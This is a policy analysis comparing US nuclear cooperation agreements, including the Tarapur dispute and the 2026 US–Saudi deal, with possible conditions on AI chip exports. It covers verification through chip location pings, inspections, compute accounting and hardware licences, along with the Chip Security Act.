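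The United States has used retransfer consent often. In August 1978 Japan asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and the United States agreed. Similar requests followed until 1988, when a new agreement gave Japan 30 years' consent in advance for transfers to Europe. Advance consent saves paperwork and lets a buyer plan, but the supplier gives up the chance to reconsider each shipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), the text of the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, contains a narrower advance consent: the Emirates may send spent fuel to France or Britain, but need further American agreement before any recovered plutonium comes back.

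A country needs American approval to reprocess fuel it bought from the United States, and also any fuel it used in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from Australia. In 1977, the Carter administration objected to Japan using its newly built reprocessing plant at Tokai. After months of talks, the administration let the plant process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. India's current agreement with the United States gives it consent to reprocess, but only in new plants under IAEA safeguards. Kerr and Nikitin note that a 2010 arrangement covers two such plants and that India would need another arrangement for a third. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), the United States can also suspend the consent on its own.

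Section 123 does not separately require fallback safeguards, but negotiators often include them because a promise of lasting inspections means little if the inspectors leave. The two governments typically promise to arrange equivalent inspections, either with the IAEA or between themselves. No fallback clause is publicly known to have taken effect. The nearest parallel is Taiwan, which lost its place in the IAEA in 1971. IAEA inspectors kept working there, partly under a three-way agreement with the United States.

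The right of return also seems never to have been used, mainly because no customer has done what would trigger it. Since 1978, India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only countries other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to have openly tested nuclear devices, and none had a 123 agreement in force at the time. The Emirati agreement adds a more likely trigger. If the Emirates break their promise not to enrich or reprocess, the United States can stop cooperation, demand its goods back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It can also have plutonium or enriched uranium removed to a third country in "exceptional circumstances" of proliferation concern.

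The United States has recovered nuclear material by other means. In 1988 it pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons and to give up its heavy water. Taiwan had not tested a nuclear device or expelled inspectors, but it depended on American protection and complied. A large power reactor would be much harder to take back, because years of operation make its core too radioactive to ship in one piece.

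Kerr and Nikitin also describe a duty to stop future exports if, for example, the president determines that a customer has seriously violated its safeguards or its agreement with the United States. But the president can waive the cut-off if it would damage American non-proliferation goals or security, so both the finding of a violation and the waiver depend on the president's judgement.

### Tarapur

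The longest dispute over an American supplier's rights concerned two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. Under a 1963 agreement, General Electric built the plant and the United States promised to supply it with enriched uranium for 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel in the plant and to accept safeguards there. The agreement did not require safeguards at India's other sites.

India's 1974 test used plutonium from the Canadian-supplied reactor, not from Tarapur. The United States asked for new assurances about Tarapur's fuel and kept supplying it, with growing delays. The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act then set a two-year deadline for full-scope safeguards. India refused to comply, arguing that the United States had made a 30-year promise and could not add a condition by changing its own law. American officials replied that each shipment had always needed a licence.

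In May 1980 the NRC unanimously refused licences for two more shipments. President Carter overruled it, hoping to keep good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46, and Congress needed both chambers to stop the president. Later requests would clearly meet the same resistance. In 1982 the United States, India and France agreed that France would take over supply, with safeguards still in place at Tarapur.

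France stopped supplying fuel in 1993, when the 1963 agreement expired and France was applying its own requirement for full-scope safeguards. China, which was not yet in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sent fuel in 1995, and Russia followed in 2001. The plant never had to close permanently, and India did not accept full-scope safeguards.

The spent fuel caused a separate dispute. The 1963 agreement allowed India to reprocess it once both governments had determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant. India built a plant nearby, but the United States never made that determination and did not take the fuel back. India therefore had to store a growing stock of radioactive waste that it regarded as a source of energy. After the agreement ended in 1993, American officials maintained that they still had a right of consent over reprocessing, and India disagreed. Even so, India left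 the fuel in storage through the 1990s and made a new agreement with the IAEA to keep the plant under inspection.

The old item-specific terms largely held after American supply stopped, but the full-scope condition that Congress added later did not. India had agreed to inspections at Tarapur in exchange for the plant. It would have received nothing new for opening its uninspected sites, which housed its weapons programme.

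Under the 1978 Act, the United States treated a stronger customer more gently. Euratom, the nuclear body of what is now the European Union, refused to give Washington the new right of consent over reprocessing, but Carter and his successors extended its supply by executive order every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Supporters of the Act could still justify some penalty for India's test, since other customers would otherwise have concluded that they could test without consequences, but that doesn't explain why the penalty fell on the one American-supplied plant where India had accepted inspectors.

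India negotiated more protection into its next agreement, in force since 2008. Varadarajan (2007) explains that consultations over a right of return must take account of America's promises of continuous fuel supply, and that India may take "corrective measures" on safeguards if American action disrupts that supply. India also won support for a fuel reserve large enough to last its reactors' lifetimes. According to a chart by the Carnegie Endowment, such a reserve would make the effect of a cut-off negligible.

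Chips do not need refuelling, so their buyers automatically have protection similar to a fuel reserve. A chip supplier that changes its terms after delivery therefore has less immediate leverage than the United States had at Tarapur, and the United States still failed there. A supplier that expects to need stricter terms later would do better if the original contract gave it the power to impose them and named the events that would trigger that power.

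### The US–Saudi agreement

The most recent 123 agreement, which American and Saudi ministers signed in July 2026, shows how far the terms can vary between neighbours. The U.S. Department of Energy promised a partnership worth many billions of dollars in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The administration sent the text to Congress in August. On 3 December, the Arab Gulf States Institute wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that it expected the agreement to take effect later that month, although the incoming Democratic majorities could make it harder to carry out.

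The United States had long wanted Saudi Arabia to accept an Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the Emirates had, but it dropped both demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which strongly criticises the deal, a separate safeguards agreement gives the IAEA extra powers only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors can enter those sites on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. If a visit does not resolve a question, the governments must consult the agency, but Saudi Arabia does not have to admit inspectors anywhere else.

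Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the full-scope rule still applies to its declared material. The new powers apply only to specific items. They would help inspectors notice if someone moved equipment out of a joint plant, but would be much less help in finding a secret plant that Saudi Arabia had built alone.

The agreement also allows the two governments, after a two-year joint study, to agree in writing to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia to 5 per cent, and after another study to 20 per cent. The Arms Control Association says the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. American media have described a "black box" plant that Saudi staff could not enter, but two side letters that may contain the details are confidential. If relations broke down, Saudi Arabia could seize such a plant, and a legal right of return would then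 depend on the Saudi government's cooperation.

The Emirates may have a claim to better terms as well. The United States promised them conditions "no less favorable" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Once the Saudi agreement takes effect, they could ask for the same path to enrichment. A supplier that makes this kind of promise to its first customer may have to offer that customer the same terms if it relaxes them for a later one.

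President Trump tried to add a term after the signing. On 23 July he wrote that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement doesn't require this, but it also doesn't oblige the United States to approve any particular export, so the administration could still withhold licences until Saudi Arabia joined.

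### US law follows the chip

The United States has no 123 agreement for AI chips and relies instead on its own export regulations, which apply to a controlled chip wherever it goes. The regulations cover shipments between foreign countries and also any "transfer (in-country)", defined to include a change in a chip's use or user within the same foreign country. A chip can therefore need a new licence even if it is not moved.

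The regulations also bar people from buying, financing, repairing or using a chip they know was exported illegally. Unlike a 123 agreement, these rules don't rest on a promise by the buyer's government. The US government can change them without negotiating, but a Malaysian court, for example, has no duty to enforce them against a Malaysian company.

The November 2026 rule on remote access can require a licence when a data centre's use changes. Morrison Foerster explains that a data centre may start out below the rule's limit on compute for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but exceed it later. The data centre then needs a licence, even if it was not party to the original sale.

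Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s from another data centre and rents 700 of them to a Chinese games company. That is just under the limit of about 760. If a second Chinese customer then rents 100 chips, the operator needs a licence. It would still need one if it split the customers between two sites that it runs as a single linked system.

The rule also applies to arrangements that predate it. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence. The 1978 nuclear law gave customers about two years. Operators could fairly complain that BIS once advised that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

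BIS says an operator that keeps serving those customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but it does not claim a right to remove the chips. It also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system.

BIS could impose a safety condition with the same legal device, by treating certain training runs as a change of use. A data centre that had licensed its chips for ordinary business would need new permission before training a model above a set size, and BIS could ask for test results first. BIS would have to show that the run raised a national security or foreign policy concern. It would also have to discover the run, which is harder than learning where a customer has its headquarters.

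### Fines, blacklists and refused sales

| Measure | Effect | Who can mostly ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil fine | Up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | A shell company with no assets in reach of American courts |
| Criminal penalty | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a deliberate violation | People who stay in countries that will not extradite them |
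| Entity List, BIS's main blacklist | Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to the listed company | A company that has all the chips it needs, or can buy through others |
| Denial order | A ban on taking part in trade in goods under US export controls, and on others supplying or servicing them for the company | A company with no need for American goods or support |

Fines work best against sellers. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei without licences. Seagate had a large business to protect and could not close and reopen under another name, as a small foreign reseller can.

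A denial order can be far more powerful. In April 2018 BIS barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from receiving American goods because it had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said its main business had stopped, because its phones and network equipment depended on American chips and software. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and agreed to ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by BIS. Few nuclear customers have accepted anything so intrusive. But President Trump had also intervened on ZTE's behalf, which shows that the decision to lift a ban can depend on one person.

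The same order would affect a data centre more slowly, because installed AI chips keep working, whereas ZTE needed a steady stream of parts for the products it was making. In 2024 Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty processors in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, a rate equal to about 6 per cent of the chips a year. Many faulty chips would work again after a restart or repair, so a buyer without spare parts or American technicians might lose a few per cent of its capacity each year. That would be a serious problem for a cloud company that has promised customers reliable service, but only a nuisance for a government intent on one dangerous project.

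### Whether a right of return makes sense for chips

Chips are much easier to send back than reactors. They are not radioactive, and a few aircraft could carry thousands of them. But they lose value quickly, so the threat of losing them weakens with time. Suppose a buyer pays $25,000 each for 60,000 chips and their market price falls by a third every year:

| Time since delivery | Market value of the chips |
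| --- | --- |
| At delivery | $1.5 billion |
| One year | $1.0 billion |
| Two years | $670 million |
| Three years | $440 million |

The risk does not shrink with the price, because the chips still do as many calculations as before and better algorithms let developers achieve more with each one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slower of the two rates estimated earlier, then after three years these 60,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 1.6 million of them at delivery. An exporter concerned about safety therefore still has reason to want old chips back, though by then their owner would lose little money by giving them up. The owner could even welcome a demand to return them if the supplier had to pay for replacements.

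Returns also take time. Under the assumptions used earlier for H100s, 60,000 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, so a buyer could finish three training runs of that size during a six-month dispute, then return every chip and keep the models. Section 123 addresses this problem for nuclear material by letting the United States demand the plutonium that a supplied reactor produced. A developer can promise to delete a model, but no inspector can be sure that it has deleted every copy.

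A right of return is therefore more useful as the last step in a procedure that begins with stopping the chips. The supplier could also let the buyer sell the chips to an approved company elsewhere or destroy them in front of witnesses instead of returning them. Leasing would strengthen the supplier's legal claim, since the buyer would never own the chips, but the buyer's government would still control the building that houses them.

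### A draft set of clauses for chips

A chip agreement on the model of section 123 might contain these terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. These duties apply to each supplied chip until the buyer returns it, passes it to an approved holder or destroys it, even if the agreement ends.
2. The buyer will obtain consent before it moves a chip to another country or gives it to a new holder. The supplier will answer within 30 days and publish a list of holders it approves in advance.
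3. The buyer will obtain consent before anyone uses supplied chips to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or publishes the weights of such a model. The supplier will consent if the developer has met the agreed safety requirements.
4. If the agreed inspectors lose access for 30 days, substitutes whom both governments have named in advance will replace them. No training run under clause 3 may start until the substitutes have access.
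5. If the supplier presents evidence that the buyer has broken clauses 2 to 4, the buyer will stop the chips concerned within two days. An arbitrator will rule within 30 days. If the arbitrator confirms the breach, the buyer will return the chips, sell them to an approved holder or destroy them before witnesses.
6. New conditions apply only to new orders. If the supplier wants to apply them to chips it has already delivered, it must offer to buy those chips back at their market price.

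The third clause contains the safety condition, which, like consent to reprocessing, lets the buyer use the goods freely until it wants to take a particular dangerous step. All six clauses cover only the supplied chips, so a buyer could avoid the third by training on another supplier's chips. To prevent this, the exporter could copy the other half of section 123 and make new deliveries conditional on a law that binds every frontier developer in the country. A buyer could then escape the wider duty by giving up future supplies, but it would still be bound by the narrower duties on the chips it already had.

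The host government would have to sign, since a private operator cannot promise that foreign inspectors may enter the country or that the police will enforce an arbitrator's ruling. The government would probably resist the fifth clause most, because a false accusation could shut down a working data centre for a month. If the supplier had to pay compensation for a failed claim, it would be more careful about making one.

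The sixth clause is meant to prevent a repeat of the Tarapur dispute. A supplier could still tighten its terms, but if it did so two years after delivery, it might have to buy back the 60,000 chips in the example for $670 million. That would discourage changes made for minor reasons while still allowing them in an emergency. The buyer's government could also point to the clause when critics say that the United States can rewrite any agreement it likes.

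## Whether conditions can be checked and enforced on chips abroad

A supplier can use its rights after delivery only if it finds out that the buyer has broken the terms. Some breaches are much easier to find than others.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates how ready 20 technical methods are. The table below draws partly on those ratings and ranks a supplier's possible questions by difficulty.

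| Question | Main methods | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the chip where it should be? | Site inspections, timed replies from the chip | Ready to use |
| Who is using it? | Identity checks, ownership searches | Each company can check its own customers, but companies rarely pool what they find |
| How much computing is it doing? | Billing records, electricity meters, counters on the chip | Records and meters are ready; counters that resist tampering need years of research |
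| Is it training a frontier model? | Software that classifies workloads, repeats of part of a declared training run | Usable with cooperative operators, largely untested against deceptive ones |
| Was the model developed and released safely? | Outside evaluations, developers' records | Evaluators can test a model they are given, but governments have no agreed pass mark |

Checking a condition against diverting chips mainly requires knowing where the chips are and who uses them. Checking a safety condition also requires knowing what the chips compute and what model that produces, and the methods for finding this out are much weaker.

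### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Exporters still struggle to determine even where their chips end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure could be quite different, because researchers have to infer it from only slightly more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

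If those 450,000 chips were all as powerful as H100s and were gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a week. Nvidia has called the diversion found by governments and reporters "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which China has only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By comparison, 450,000 is a lot, even if the two counts overlap.

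The known smuggling cases are getting bigger. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025, involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer in a smuggling case worth billions, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). In September C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted chips were still reaching China through routes including universities and South-East Asian middlemen.

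On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours. He had previously denied that any chips were being diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) reports that, according to the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

BIS has few people to investigate all this. It finds diversion through trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad and was making roughly 1,500 checks a year on foreign buyers of all kinds of controlled products, from machine tools to chips. The IAEA carries out about twice as many verification activities for nuclear safeguards alone. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS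 in the 2026 financial year, up from about $191 million, and the think tank IAPS recommended approving the request.

### Counting chips on site

An inspector visiting a data centre can look for missing chips by checking a random sample rather than every serial number. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 chips and 500 of them are gone. If the inspector picks 60 chips at random from the list and asks to see them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95 per cent. If only 50 were gone, the inspector would have to check nearly 600 to have the same chance. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a large diversion but can easily miss a small one, which is acceptable if the purpose is to stop somebody from building a large cluster elsewhere.

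Inspectors can only check sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Epoch could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in.

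CSET compared site inspections with four other ways of locating a chip: asking the owner to send it in, inspecting it by video, relying on inventory software, and having the chip report its position electronically. It judged whether each method's results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site inspections and one electronic method, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

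### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, so the server can tell which chip answered. This signed proof is called attestation.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go out and come back, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

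distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Each millisecond therefore allows for at most 100 kilometres. For example, a landmark in Singapore might contact a chip licensed for use in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
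| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes |

A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved. The server can try many times and use the fastest reply. Several landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

Landmarks need to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam. A landmark in Singapore would be too far away to confirm this.

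AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals are not secure enough and often do not penetrate the walls of data centres. Timed replies are less precise than GPS, but an export licence usually depends on which country a chip is in, not its exact location.

Companies have already built much of the technology for verifying a chip's location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation and network delays to estimate which country a chip is in, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to Outlook Business'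 *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. These examples suggest that the method can identify a chip's country under ordinary conditions. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler, because Alphabet is tracking chips in its own buildings and Nvidia's customers can choose not to install the software.

The method is also cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and site inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than this method in any of them. But CSET warns that the method has serious limitations and would reserve inspections for following up on suspicious results.

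IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a similar combination, with timed replies as the first check and a video call or visit if something looks wrong. It notes that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet switched on. A supplier would therefore need to set a date by which each chip must first report, and decide how long a chip can go without replying before someone visits.

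### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind compulsory for exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware or physical measures, and lets the Commerce Department decide which to require. According to Newsroom America, the options include data centre inspections, company statements and ping-based checks.

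The strength of the law would depend on that choice, because a company's statement that its chips have not moved is much weaker evidence than a signed and timed reply from each chip. Rehman also points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so operators might have time to prepare.

The deadlines have grown longer since lawmakers introduced the bill:

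| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting tampering and failed checks | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

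If the March version became law at the end of 2026, exporters might not need basic mechanisms until the end of 2027, or stronger ones until the end of 2030. The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already in a foreign data centre that stay there.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia reportedly told Representative Foster, a physicist who has designed chips. Bot Mutiny describes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

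A sponsor's memory of private conversations isn't strong evidence by itself, but Fleet Intelligence supports it. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in. The association is right that nobody has tested a compulsory system across millions of chips that pass through distributors and resellers. Its claim of "potentially infeasible" is much harder to defend, particularly because the bill also accepts inspections.

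Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a letter in which trade groups also called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. To address fears of hidden controls, the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids back doors and kill switches. But the clause it cites only bars reading the bill as requiring them.

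By early December 2026, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were due to release the final text that month. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the Act to the defence bill has limited debate.

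Rehman notes that the Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. The Act would not directly improve AI safety, but Rehman argues that this record-keeping should be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty on AI.

### Who is using the chips, and how much

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or being used by an intermediary with ties to China.

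Suppliers therefore also need customer records. A cloud company can check a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose, and IAPS says automated searches of company records can help uncover hidden owners. But AI chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each company may know only its direct buyer.

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, shows how this can go wrong even with a large customer. Gioino reports that, according to the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, although BIS had neither blacklisted the company nor formally told Nvidia that the sales needed a licence. Huang has said that, to the best of his knowledge,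 Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Whatever investigators conclude, neither Nvidia nor BIS seems to have had a clear duty to tell the other what it knew.

Measuring how much computing a customer does is fairly easy if the cloud provider cooperates. Ansari rates billing records as ready to use because providers already log the type of chip, the hours and the power consumed. But each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover a company that runs its own data centre. The EU, the United States and the UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical check on those figures.

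Electricity use provides a rough check on whether a site could have trained a large model. If an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws about one kilowatt, then under the assumptions used earlier a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 2 gigawatt-hours last year can't have trained such a model on H100s in that time. If it used 20, it might have trained one, but the electricity might also have gone to other computing, such as weather forecasting. Newer chips do more operations per unit of electricity, so an inspector would also need to know which chips the site has.

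The most direct evidence would come from the chip itself. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to deceive. A counter that could withstand such an operator would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, these counters would be in wide use some time between 2031 and 2034.

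### Recognising a frontier training run

Safety conditions matter most when a developer trains a powerful new model, so an inspector has to distinguish that training from other heavy computing. Software can partly do this using patterns of power use, memory and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, in data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything.

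Classifiers that accurate can help a regulator decide where to look, but a flag wouldn't prove a breach. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters, 20 of which are running undeclared training, and the classifiers are right about 95 per cent of each group. They would flag 19 of the 20 and also 49 of the other 980, so almost three-quarters of the flagged clusters would be false positives. The classifiers also don't distinguish training a frontier model from training a small one for reading X-rays.

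An inspector can learn more by repeating part of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The inspector chooses an interval at random, runs it again on trusted chips and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the run is divided into 1,000 equal intervals and the inspector repeats ten, the check uses about 1 per cent as much compute as the original run.

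A successful repeat is good evidence that the developer has described that run honestly, but the site may also have done other work. The inspector would therefore have to compare the total computing the developer has declared with what the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If the declared work accounts for 80 per cent of that, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations remain, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Idle chips could explain that gap, so the inspector would also need good records of downtime.

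Koopmanschap and Barten think a strict enough regime could prevent violations at known sites. It would combine inspectors who are always present, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. Inspectors would have chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were doing. This may be technically sufficient, but it would require far more of a buyer than any current chip deal does. Cryptographic methods would prove the same things without revealing a developer's secrets, but they are among the least mature methods that Ansari reviews.

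### Checking the model itself

At the last step, inspectors can test the model instead of examining chips. To check that they have the right model, they can compare a digital fingerprint of its weights file, supplied by the developer, with the fingerprint of the model that the developer later releases. But any further training changes the fingerprint, so a condition would have to specify which changes require new tests.

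Special hardware could eventually make it possible to confirm, without an inspector present, that a developer had run an agreed set of tests on a particular model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe placing a second processor beside each AI chip to produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do. They discuss using it to verify compliance with safety rules at data centres that train and test models.

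Buyers and sellers would both have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that several countries review together, with inspectors at the factories and thorough tests on a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Rival blocs could also each supply a processor and require the two to agree. None of these measures would show whether the tests were good enough.

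### How quickly a cut-off would bite

A supplier that finds a breach can refuse to sell the buyer more chips, but the buyer may not need replacements for years. The largest American cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years, which suggests they expect chips to remain useful for about that long.

A cut-off would affect the buyer's competitive position much sooner. Suppose that 6 per cent of the chips in the hypothetical country with 105,000 H100s fail permanently each year, which is probably an overestimate. Suppose also that a rival of the same size multiplies its computing power by 2.5 each year, in line with the growth in chip sales, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year.

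| Time since the cut-off | Chips still working | Computing power compared with the rival | Chips needed for the same work with the methods of the cut-off date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the cut-off | 105,000 | 100% | 105,000 |
| One year | 98,700 | 38% | 296,000 |
| Two years | 92,800 | 14% | 835,000 |
| Three years | 87,200 | 5% | 2.4 million |

After two years the country has a seventh of its rival's computing power and would struggle to compete with it in selling AI services. But it can train better models than it could when it was cut off, if it keeps up with new methods. The threat of a cut-off should therefore work best on a buyer that is still building up its computing power, such as the Emirates, whose planned campus depends on hundreds of thousands of new chips a year.

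Smuggling would lessen the effect of a cutoff. Tavenner cites an estimate that about 225,000 chips a year reached China despite the controls, more than twice the hypothetical country's entire stock. A small country would not have China's networks of middlemen, but it would need far fewer chips.

The supplier could also withhold support and updates. Existing programs would keep running, but engineers would have more and more trouble running new models written for newer versions of Nvidia's software. Cloud customers would probably leave before the chips became useless. But withholding security updates would be a poor way to enforce a safety condition, because it would make the models at the site easier to steal.

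### Chips that need a current licence

Access could be cut off much faster if chips stopped working without a valid licence. In an earlier interview with Reuters, Foster wanted rules that would prevent a chip from starting up without an export licence. Bot Mutiny reports that Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and the system would verify that licence before a chip could connect.

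The length of the licence would determine how much computing a buyer could do after breaching its conditions. If the supplier refused to renew a 30-day licence for 60,000 H100s, the buyer could still perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations before the chips stopped. To keep that below 10²⁵, the supplier would have to issue licences lasting less than five days. Larger clusters would need even shorter licences, and a brief fault in the licensing system could then shut down every buyer's computers, including a hospital's.

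A licence could instead allow a fixed number of operations. The supplier could grant enough for ordinary business and require test results before granting more for a large training run. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a per cent of an H100, but nobody has shown a working prototype.

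Licences would also apply only to new chips. Because sales are growing fast, chips made before such a rule might supply only about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power three years later. But a developer needs only roughly 32,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, less than 0.2 per cent of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted. Suppliers would still need inspectors to find and check the older chips for as long as they last.

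## What governments have attached to chip sales so far

The United States has set almost all the known conditions on AI chip sales. It began requiring licences for advanced chips going to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including the Gulf states. Companies there then needed approval from the US government, so it could ask for something in return.

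### The assurances behind Microsoft's investment in G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wanted American chips, but officials in Washington distrusted its links with Huawei and other Chinese firms. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and host G42's AI services on its cloud. G42 had reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

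Microsoft said the agreement would keep Chinese entities from using its technology to train AI systems, which is a diversion condition. Microsoft and G42 also promised to follow best practice in developing and deploying AI responsibly, and to comply with laws on responsible AI, which sounds like a safety condition. Neither company has published the text, so outsiders can't tell what the promise requires. It might oblige G42 to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, or it might equally refer to a general policy on fairness and transparency, since technology companies use "responsible AI" for both.

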